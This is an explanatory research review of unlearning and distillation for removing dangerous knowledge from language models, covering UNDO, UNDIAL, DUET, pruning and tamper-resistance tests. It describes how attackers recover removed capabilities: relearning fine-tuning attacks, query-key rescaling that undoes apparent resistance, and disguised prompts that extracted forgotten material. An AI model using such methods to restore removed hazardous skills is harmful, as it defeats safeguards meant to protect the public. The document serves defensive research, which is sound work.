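Since the student copies probabilities, a developer needs to check the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that a model could no longer give in answer to any test question after it learned newer ones. When the model had learned the older facts from repeated statements, it kept about 69 percent of the increase in log-probability that they had gained from that training. Later training caused that forgetting, not deliberate unlearning, but an unlearned teacher could also retain knowledge in its probabilities that its answers don't show. This would be a particular concern if the teacher still gets some forbidden questions right, as the RMU teacher does in arithmetic.

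The developer also has to test the teacher with more than direct questions. It could run the original model and the unlearned teacher on retain text close to the forbidden subject, then compare the probabilities they give to revealing tokens. In the data-center example, it would check the probability of Y after "The company's data center is in". If the teacher still gives Y a probability near 0.45, the student will probably learn it.

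An average over all tokens could hide such a leak. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how biased and neutral prompts changed a model's predictions on the same text. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences in a sequence accounted for about 70 percent of that sequence's total difference. The largest differences are therefore worth checking individually.

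As with traces inside a model, an apparent leak matters only if it exceeds what you would see in an oracle, a model trained without the forgotten data. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that even when a model was trained without TOFU's forget set, a considerable share of its answers contained the supposedly forgotten information.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) trains classifiers to recognize forget-set examples from the internal representations of the original model and the unlearned teacher. It flags an example as risky when both classifiers identify it confidently. But a fresh student may not receive remnants that don't show in the teacher's outputs, so a flag is a reason to examine those outputs more closely, not proof that the capability will pass on.

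If the developer finds a leak, it can unlearn the teacher further or remove the revealing tokens from the distillation loss, as Tang and colleagues did with animal names. Removing tokens is practical for a place name but would be much harder for dangerous biology, which shares vocabulary with ordinary biology.

The most direct check is to distill the teacher into a small fresh network, then compare how quickly that network and an equally small oracle learn the forbidden skill. A relearning attack on a small student exposed the tree-story failure. A good result would still not guarantee safety at full scale. In one of Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, accuracy on the unseen answers jumped to 100 percent once the student had enough examples, so a short trial could stop just before the leak appears.

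## What does it cost, and can a partly noised network do the job for less?

A fresh student has to learn everything its teacher can do, so Lee and colleagues trained theirs for as many steps as the original models. To reduce this training, they developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a partly noised copy of the unlearned model. More noise makes the forgetting last longer but takes more distillation to repair. In their small models, UNDO was nearly as robust as retraining on filtered data and took fewer training steps. On a real pretrained model, it did not clearly outperform methods that need less compute.

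### Damaging a copy and repairing it

UNDO starts with ordinary unlearning, which produces a teacher with the weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$. The developer then copies the teacher and changes every weight in the copy:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise from Xavier initialization, a standard way to choose a network's starting weights. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each old weight that is removed, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Finally, the developer distills the teacher into the damaged copy. Distillation stops when the copy reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the skills it should keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

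Suppose one weight is 0.8 and its random number is −0.5. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times (-0.5)$, or 0.29. Other settings change the same weight as follows:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
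| 1 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

At $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains of the old weights. If $\beta$ is also 1, the network has ordinary random weights, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. At $\beta = 0$, UNDO adds no noise and only shrinks the weights. Lee and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.1$, where shrinking still accounts for most of the change.

The two-weight model from the oracle-matching example shows why shrinking can help. Its output on a Korean prompt was $g \times k$, and training it to match the oracle left $g$ at 0 and $k$ at 1.5. Shrinking it with $\alpha = 0.6$ lowers $k$ to 0.6. The output is still 0, which is also the teacher's output, so distillation gives no reason to restore $k$. An attacker who then trains the model to output 2 makes slower progress:

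| Model before the attack | Output after 3 steps | Output after 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, not shrunk | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shrunk with $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.83 | 1.99 |
| Shrunk with $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.24 | 1.52 |
| Fresh | 0.11 | 0.94 |

This toy model has no other skill to lose, but in a language model the same shrinking also damages its English. Repairing that damage takes nearly all the compute. If the model's English also depends on $k$, the repair may restore part of $k$.

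### How much robustness the compute buys

To measure the trade-off, Lee and colleagues started from models unlearned with MaxEnt and raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, using five random seeds. They defined robustness and compute relative to a model trained on filtered data:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}, \qquad \text{compute} = \frac{S_{\text{UNDO}}}{S_{\text{filtered}}}$$

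$P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten skill after a relearning attack, and $S$ is the number of training steps. If the attack brings an unlearned model to 90 percent accuracy, a filtered model to 50 percent, and an UNDO model to 70 percent, the UNDO model's robustness is 50 percent. Robustness compares performance after a fixed attack, so 50 percent doesn't mean that attacking the UNDO model takes half as much effort as attacking the filtered one.

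Robustness rose with $\alpha$, and so did the number of steps needed for the repair. In the language task, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to slow the relearning of Korean noticeably. The arithmetic models needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement, but beyond that their robustness initially rose more steeply with compute.

In a separate test on the language task, $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$. Full-strength noise ($\beta$ = 1) helped when $\alpha$ was 0.1, but at most other settings a $\beta$ of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 worked about as well or better. The team also tried adding the noise in several rounds, with some distillation after each. For the same total noise, distillation was faster when they added it all at once, although they didn't test this thoroughly.

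Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of perfect data filtering using 60 to 80 percent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

The compute saving is smaller than it looks because it is measured in steps. If the teacher is the same size as the student, a distillation step takes about a third more arithmetic than an ordinary training step on the same amount of text, so 60 to 80 percent of the steps is about 80 to 107 percent of the arithmetic. The saving also applies only to a developer that already has a trained model. A developer that knew in advance what to remove would have to pretrain a model and then run UNDO, instead of training once on filtered data.

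A less damaged network takes less data to repair. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair took about 35 percent of the pretraining data in the language task and 20 percent in arithmetic. For the language model that is about 700 million tokens, compared with the 8 million in the relearning attack. The developer has to do the repair only once, but an attacker also has to succeed only once before sharing the result.

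### Distilling into the existing weights

Other unlearning methods use distillation without a new or damaged network, so they need far less compute. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match an edited version of its own predictions. To make the target at each position in the forget text, it lowers the logit of the actual next token by a fixed amount $\gamma$ and applies softmax.

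In the toy example, the logits are 2.0 for "mat", 0.75 for "sofa" and 0.05 for "moon". Subtracting a $\gamma$ of 3 from the logit for "mat" lowers it to −1, which changes the probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. "Sofa" is now the most likely token and is still about twice as likely as "moon". UNDIAL's training settles because it has a fixed endpoint, whereas GradDiff keeps pushing the correct token's probability down.

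"Robust" in the paper's full title refers to that stability. Dong and colleagues showed that the method tolerates different settings, larger forget sets and repeated requests to forget. With a $\gamma$ of 10, a measure of how much memorized text GPT-Neo, a small open language model, would reproduce fell from 0.202 to 0.019. Its average accuracy on six language tests barely changed, from 50.3 to 49.9 percent, but a measure of how natural its writing was fell from 0.718 to 0.450. These tests measure the model's outputs, so they don't show how quickly it would relearn the text.

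In *DUET*, the teacher is given an instruction to avoid a subject. The student starts with the same weights and learns to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits for the first token of each answer. For Harry Potter, the method used 100 questions about the books and some unrelated ones, about 2,200 tokens in all, compared with about 1.44 million in the books. Training on complete answers instead of the first token did little to improve forgetting and harmed general knowledge.

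The researchers also tested the method on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing gives a score of about 25 percent on both WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU after unlearning biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU after unlearning cyber (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 43.7 | 58.1 |
| RMU with a retain set | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
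| DUET | 29.4 | 60.6 | 26.6 | 60.7 |

DUET's scores are very good for such a small amount of training, but they measure only the model's answers. Questions disguised as academic research or fan fiction still got the Harry Potter information out of the DUET model about 36 percent of the time. The researchers note that a model might refuse to answer while keeping the knowledge. That seems likely here because the student starts from the original weights, as the fast relearner in the oracle-matching experiment did, but only a fine-tuning attack would show whether it is true.

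Luong and Chen's method, SHIFT, is closer to UNDO because it also shrinks and repairs a copy of the model, but it uses the copy only to estimate an oracle's predictions and then discards it. In one test on TOFU, they shrank a copy halfway toward its weights from before fine-tuning and retrained it for 32 steps. The change in the copy's predictions recovered about 80 percent of the difference between the original model and the oracle on forgotten answers.

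### UNDO against other robust methods

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with UNDIAL, RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) on their language and arithmetic tasks. SAM searches for weights at which small changes hardly affect the outputs, so that fine-tuning has to move the model further to restore a skill. The researchers tried eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise and twelve learning rates for UNDIAL. For UNDO, they used $\alpha = 0.6$ and varied how closely the student had to match the teacher on the skills it was meant to keep.

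Each model was tested before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning and after 500. Unlearning with GradDiff or MaxEnt alone looked good at first but weakened quickly. SAM and RepNoise, although designed to resist relearning, also lost much of their advantage under the longer attack. Among these methods, UNDO best combined keeping wanted capabilities with forgetting unwanted ones at every attack strength, but it did not match data filtering.

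UNDO had an advantage in this comparison because it received much more training than the other methods. But the oracle-matching experiment suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the difference. UNDO also damages the remnants before the training begins.

### The test on dangerous knowledge

The most realistic test used WMDP's biology and cyber questions and Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues first had trouble with the unlearning. They suspected that WMDP's forget and retain texts differed in so many incidental ways that a model could tell them apart without isolating the dangerous knowledge. They therefore used Google's Gemini Flash to turn both into questions and answers in the same format, and used these for unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU.

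They then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Google's pretraining data wasn't available, so the student learned from a mixture of mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations. Distillation used 300 million tokens, 0.015 percent of the number Google had used for pretraining.

The researchers attacked the models with several mixes of data, text lengths and learning rates, and reported the most successful attack on each method. Some attacks shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning, and RepNoise withstood these less well than the others. UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods, compared with unlearning alone.

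But the student was also worse at everything else. This is how well Gemma-2-2B recovered on MMLU after different amounts of damage:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that worked well in the small models, the score was no better than guessing. Even the milder damage removed so much general knowledge that UNDO had no clear lead. On biology, no other method was better at both keeping general knowledge and forgetting the targeted material, but several offered a similar balance. On cyber questions, UNDO was only competitive. SAM, RepNoise and plain unlearning gave comparable results with much less training.

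Lee and colleagues think the main reason is undertraining. They expect a company with the original data and more computing power to repair a more heavily damaged model. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models did at $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, or roughly 1,300 to 2,300 times as many as Lee and colleagues used.

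The WMDP runs took about seven hours each on one H200, a data-center chip. At the same speed, the longer repair would take 9,000 to 16,000 chip-hours for a model of this size, which is a lot for a small research team but modest for a large AI company. A leading model would take far more, because it has many more weights and more training data.

Repairing the student with more training could also restore some of the knowledge that UNDO was supposed to remove, because dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. But an unrepaired model can appear robust only because it is bad at learning anything, and *Distance Is Not Enough* argues that a model whose usefulness has collapsed isn't meaningfully robust. A better test would train the damaged student until its MMLU score returned to 0.55 and then repeat the relearning attacks.

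### Is 30 percent of retraining too much?

Fabien Roger, who had earlier studied with Aghyad Deeb whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, found the results underwhelming. He had hoped for nearly perfect robustness at about 1 percent of pretraining compute. By his reading, even 50 percent robustness takes around 30 percent of the compute for training from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". His figures fit the language task, where robustness rises roughly in a straight line with compute, so twice the compute would give full robustness.

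Roger also doubted that anyone would want the middle of that range. A developer that spends half the cost of retraining is already spending close to what a full distillation costs, gets less protection, and takes a risk by damaging an expensive model.

The UNDO team replied that the percentages are meant to compare different amounts of noise, not to give fixed compute requirements. They said companies probably have faster ways to distill. Companies might also distill into a smaller model, although UNDO would then have to start from a noised version of that model rather than of the teacher. The team also stressed the strength of their attack, which brought even the arithmetic oracle, a model never trained on multiplication or division, to 50 percent accuracy.

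These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that UNDO would take little compute in practice. Withstanding a strong attack makes the robustness more impressive but doesn't reduce the compute needed. The point about faster distillation could matter more. One commenter expected full distillation to take only about 10 percent of the compute for pretraining, and the team was surprised that it took about as much as pretraining. They suggested this might be because they had kept the temperature at 1, because they had trained their original models so briefly that distillation's compute looked large by comparison, or both. Neither explanation has been tested, and raising the temperature might also increase leakage to the student.

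The savings on labels are also uncertain. Roger pointed out that a developer could label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use it to sort the rest of the data. The team answered that unlearning starts from behavior the developer has already seen in a model. The developer can test and improve the unlearned teacher before distillation, but sees the effects of filtering only after pretraining. Roger thought such tests might reveal little, because unlearning can hide a skill without changing every prediction that would teach it to the student.

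He did concede that partial noising has one good use. A developer could run UNDO with about 10 percent of the compute that retraining takes, see whether the forgetting carries over, and then decide whether to do a full distillation.

### When a developer already distills

If a developer already plans to distill a model, the only extra work is to apply unlearning to the teacher first, which takes little training. Developers often distill a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples.

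This argument favors Unlearn-and-Distill more than UNDO. UNDO starts the student as a noised copy of the teacher, which doesn't work for a smaller student because it has fewer weights. Unlearn-and-Distill starts with a fresh student, so a developer that was already going to train one from the teacher's logits has already planned for the step that uses the most compute.

Some production distillation starts with a student that has already been trained. DeepSeek made its small R1 models in 2025 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by the full-sized R1. Alibaba pretrained its smaller Qwen3 models, released the same year, before distilling larger ones into them. Applying unlearning to the teacher wouldn't remove what such a student had already learned. The developer would have to apply it to the student as well, which would be ordinary unlearning in existing weights.

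Google's practice is a better fit because it uses distillation during pretraining. According to its 2025 report on Gemma 3, the students learned from a sample of 256 tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary. A teacher unlearned with MaxEnt gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens on forbidden text, so the sample would be a different random set each time. On average, these samples should still teach the student nothing useful, but the published Unlearn-and-Distill experiments don't cover this setup.

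According to the UNDO paper, developers typically distill before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This lets them revise the post-training without distilling again, and post-training a smaller model costs less. The developer would therefore have to decide what to remove before distillation. If it later found another dangerous skill, it would need to unlearn the teacher again and repeat the distillation, or accept weaker unlearning in the finished model.

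Even if distillation cost nothing, users would still be affected by any harm the unlearning did to the teacher's other skills, because the student copies it. A developer can limit this by keeping the original teacher for its own controlled use and releasing only the student.

### Damaging fewer weights

UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, including those that have nothing to do with the forgotten skill. If a developer could damage only the weights the skill depends on, there would be less to repair. Roger expected such targeted damage to be the way to get robust forgetting with 1 percent of the pretraining compute, and the UNDO team agreed that the idea was promising.

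Forget-Retain Pruning, the method in *Distance Is Not Enough*, zeroes large weights whose inputs are strong on forget text and weak on retain text. The rationale is that in a simple layer, the update to a weight is proportional to its input, so fine-tuning on harmless text barely changes a weight whose input is close to zero on such text. The protection is weaker against an attacker who has data similar to the forget text, because that data activates the same inputs.

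The method needs no distillation and no further training. The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has between five and six times as many weights as Gemma-2-2B. They attacked the models by fine-tuning on retain data:

| Model | WMDP cyber before attack (%) | WMDP cyber after attack (%) | MMLU before attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
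| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

Pruning lasted much better than RMU, but it lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, about twice the loss that UNDO caused in Gemma-2-2B. The attack was also milder than Lee and colleagues' attacks, which included forget-type data. In a separate test on TOFU with a smaller model, pruning still helped when the attacker used both kinds of data. Adding distillation might repair the damage to general knowledge, but the paper doesn't test this.

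*LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) uses gradients to choose which weights to add noise to before unlearning. Noise made the forgetting slightly more thorough on TOFU. For example, adding it to all the weights reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones from 0.084 to 0.072. This overlap measures only the model's outputs, so it is weak evidence about relearning.

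Some evidence also supports avoiding damage altogether. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports on 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Forgetting tended to last if it occurred while the loss on retain data was still within 0.1 percent of its starting value. The attack could usually reverse forgetting that occurred later.

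This seems to contradict UNDO, which does far more than 0.1 percent damage. The difference may be that UNDO's developer repairs the model before release, using a teacher that doesn't show the skill. When ordinary unlearning damages a model, an attacker's fine-tuning can repair the damage and bring the skill back in the process. If this explanation is right, stopping UNDO's repair early could leave an attacker some easy gains, which is another reason to finish the repair in the WMDP test.

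*RepSelect* (2026) also tries to change only what is specific to the forget set. Before each update, it removes the largest shared patterns from the gradients, on the theory that a fine-tuning attacker can easily reverse changes made along them. The tests covered dangerous knowledge, facts about real people, and tendencies such as flattery, in three model families. After relearning, the drop in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with five other methods, including UNDIAL. UNDO wasn't among them, so it's unclear whether RepSelect or UNDO would do better for the same compute.

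No later study seems to have tried UNDO itself on a model larger than Gemma-2-2B, or combined targeted damage with distillation. How well the combination works may depend on what is being removed. A comment in the discussion of UNDO suggests that individual facts are good targets because they often depend on a small part of the network. A broad ability such as deception draws on many other abilities, so a developer might have to damage almost as much of the model as UNDO does.

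## Does slow relearning show that the knowledge is gone?

Slow relearning is evidence that a model has lost knowledge, but it isn't proof. The speed depends not only on how much knowledge remains in the weights but also on how much the attack data teaches and how easily the network trains, so a model can relearn slowly when its weights still hold the knowledge or learn quickly when they hold none. This matters for distilled students because nearly all the evidence that their forgetting lasts comes from relearning attacks.

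### What relearning speed mixes together

The arithmetic oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiments reached about 50 percent accuracy on multiplication and division under attack, and none of that accuracy came from remnants. The oracle learned the skill from the attack data, probably with some help from what it already knew about numbers and word problems. If an unlearned model reached 70 percent under the same attack, remnants could explain only the extra 20 points.

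The data used in an attack can sometimes supply nearly all of the missing knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of those proteins. Fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest models.

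*SHRED* (2026) measures how much the attack data contributes, using models that had unlearned part of TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 40 of the forgotten examples for 200 steps. The baseline was the improvement of a model retrained without the forget set and then fine-tuned on the same 40 examples.

Damage to the network further complicates the measurement. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that was ruined by running training backward on the forget set with nothing to protect other skills. A relearning attack then raised the model's general accuracy from 26 to 55 percent, and its score on the forgotten material rose too. The paper attributes these gains to the attack partly repairing a broken model, not to the return of specific knowledge. Three Llama models that unlearning had ruined in a similar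 way stayed broken under attack and recovered almost nothing, but that isn't evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected to measuring unlearning by relearning time, because it has no reliable baseline and gives misleading results for methods designed to slow fine-tuning. They designed a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning new information.

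They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

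where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on some of the facts, called $T$, and test it only on the others, called $V$. Since $T$ doesn't teach the answers in $V$, any large improvement on $V$ must come from information still in the weights. The attack works because retraining on $T$ undoes the model's general tendency to hide this kind of fact.

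The main experiments used plain text to unlearn facts from Llama 3 8B. The attacker then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions, trying six learning rates, and tested it on 157 others. The facts included historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For knowledge from pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy with all three unlearning methods, which included GradDiff and RMU. On the historical dates, the attack still worked when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25 percent.

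The 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, though most of the knowledge was still there. The figure is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Both accuracies include lucky guesses, and guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original scored 75 percent and the unlearned model 66 percent, the recovery rate would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have recovered 82 percent of the original's accuracy above guessing.

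As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. Its best score on the untaught birthdays was 31.2 percent, not far above guessing. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods. Facts added by fine-tuning were therefore much easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and tests that use fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

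*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides similar evidence with whole subjects. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on material from either the biology or the cyber part of WMDP also brought back forgotten knowledge of the other subject, but fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't. Text about hacking doesn't teach biology, so this looks like recovery rather than relearning.

Later papers have adopted Deeb and Roger's test but don't always score it the same way. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts the accuracy before the attack from the accuracy after it. A model that goes from 45 to 55 percent has a smaller rise than one that goes from 25 to 50, but leaves its attacker with more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns that this difference is hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies, and measures recovered knowledge by post-attack accuracy on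 the facts the attack didn't teach.

A low score on the test doesn't guarantee that the facts are gone, because each fact could be hidden separately in the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also needs independent facts, so Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others.

No published study seems to have applied this test to distilled students. It doesn't suit Lee and colleagues' main tasks, because a model trained on any Korean text learns something about other Korean text, and a model trained on some multiplication problems can learn the rule for the rest. It would suit their WMDP models better. Their attacks on those models used forget-set material from the same subject as the test questions, so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from new learning.

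### Changing how a model trains without changing what it does

Deeb and Roger's test estimates whether information remains. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that a model with no such information doesn't have to be slow to fine-tune. Some of them had also worked on RepNoise and SpecDef.

Part of their argument uses a change to a model's weights that leaves its outputs exactly the same. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token gets lists of numbers called queries and keys. The model multiplies queries by keys to work out how strongly one token influences another. Multiplying all the query weights by a number $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every product unchanged.

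Training is a different matter. Take a toy model with one query weight and one key weight, whose output is their product. The training target is 7, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.002:

| $\alpha$ | Query weight | Key weight | Output before training | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6.03 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.375 | 6 | 6.51 |
| 1/24 | 0.083 | 72 | 6 | 16.37 |

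All three versions give the same answer before training. With $\alpha=8$, one step covers about half the distance to the target instead of less than 3 percent, because a large query weight now multiplies every change in the key weight. With $\alpha=1/24$, the step overshoots badly. For plain gradient descent, setting $\alpha$ to 8 is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 64 for the original key weights and dividing it by 64 for the original query weights. Whether that helps or hurts a real network depends on which weights need to change.

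SpecDef uses a change of this general kind to hinder an attacker. An attacker can also use such a change to speed up training, and one option, rescaling queries and keys, needs no data or extra training. A guarantee based only on the information a model contains must therefore hold for the version of the model that trains fastest.

But this doesn't rule out a useful guarantee, since even the fastest version might be slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues therefore built an example with no information and immediate recovery. The input $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the same as the input. The model outputs $aX$ and has $a=0$ when the developer releases it. Its output is always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

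$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

At $a=0$ the slope is −1, so one step at a learning rate of 1 sets $a$ to 1, and the model is right every time.

This model need not have unlearned anything. A developer could train its other weights on harmless data and leave $a$ at 0, so the weights would contain no information from harmful data. The model learns in one step because the input already contains the answer in a usable form. In a language model, features learned from harmless text might also make the answer easy to learn. If so, fast relearning doesn't prove that remnants of the knowledge survived either.

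A model can also relearn slowly while still holding the knowledge. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. It trains once on a secret label, +1 or −1, and then 50 times on harmless examples whose label is 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the secret first moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and the harmless examples then shrink it to a magnitude of about 0.0005 without changing its sign. Fine-tuning the model to output the secret label now takes almost as long as if it had never seen that label, but anyone who inspects the weight can still read the secret from its sign.

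An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, shows how relearning times can mislead. The researchers trained it to sort news into four categories and then made it unlearn two of them. It relearned them after an average of 252 updates. A pretrained model that had never done the sorting task needed 75, while one with random weights hadn't succeeded after 1,000. In one run, rescaling the unlearned model's queries and keys cut relearning from 280 updates to 25, even though the usual comparison with a model that never learned the skill would suggest that it had forgotten completely. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers didn't rescale the model that had never done the task, which was also much worse at the categories the unlearned model kept.

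### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested two models with 6.9 billion weights that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one on unfiltered data and one on data from which they had filtered dangerous biology. The attack fine-tuned each model on 1,172 WMDP biology questions in 293 updates and kept another 100 questions for testing. These are the averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after each accuracy:

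| Model | $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 8 | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 1/24 | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed any knowledge from the unfiltered model. A relearning curve from a single version of a model can therefore be misleading.

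The held-out questions are a better test of knowledge because the attack didn't directly supply their answers. On them, rescaling narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6.0. The paper's introduction calls the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. That claim is too strong, because the remaining gap could reflect knowledge that the filtered model lacks.

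The 6-point difference could also be noise, since it is only six questions out of 100, and all three runs used the same 100. The runs were short and used one simple training method at one learning rate. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, describes the original attack as fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, which is far more data. The new experiment had no run with $\alpha=8$ on the unfiltered model. An attacker would choose the best rescaling for either model, so a fair comparison should use the best rescaling for each.

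Rosati, Carbo and colleagues are more careful in their discussion. They limit their conclusion about the two models to these runs and this amount of training, and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. They do rule out a guarantee of slow recovery that relies only on how much information a model contains.

O'Brien and his coauthors on *Deep Ignorance* don't seem to have published a reply to the rescaling result. O'Brien doesn't discuss rescaling in his 2026 post, but he says that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture". His reasons are that attackers can fine-tune a filtered model on relevant data or put the missing information in its prompt.

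### Resistance to which attack?

RepNoise shows how much a result can depend on which attacks researchers try. In Lee and colleagues' WMDP tests, the attacks that weakened it most began by shrinking every weight by only 5 percent, which adds no knowledge of biology or hacking. Deeb and Roger defeated RepNoise without shrinking the weights. They tried many learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

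To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made 14 versions of a news classifier that gave identical, uninformative outputs but differed in the size of one set of internal weights. At a fixed learning rate, the full-sized version typically recovered in one step. The version with those weights at 2 percent of full size took about 300 steps, and the version at 1.5 percent didn't recover within 500. Raising the learning rate to compensate for the smaller weights would have made all but one of the slower versions recover exactly as fast as the full-sized one. The exception had those weights set to zero, so this attack couldn't train it.

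Different attacks can also recover different amounts of knowledge from the same model. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning, pruning and direct edits to the weights restored much of the forgotten knowledge, but a method that reads predictions from a model's internal layers did not detect it. A developer who used only that method could conclude that the knowledge was gone. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) therefore reports separate scores for relearning on the forgotten subject, fine-tuning on other subjects, and prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

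Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous tests of open-weight models need to use the full range of tampering methods, and note that little infrastructure exists for such tests. The technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

### What this means for distilled students

Nobody seems to have rescaled a distilled student before attacking it, so what these results mean for Unlearn-and-Distill is a matter of inference.

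The oracle-matching experiment is probably the most reliable, because its two students differed only in their initial weights. The student that started as the reference model relearned Korean faster. Remnants of Korean in its weights are a natural explanation, but those weights might also have been easier to train in general. Training both students on a language that neither had ever learned would help distinguish these explanations. If the same student learned that language faster too, remnants of Korean couldn't be the whole reason.

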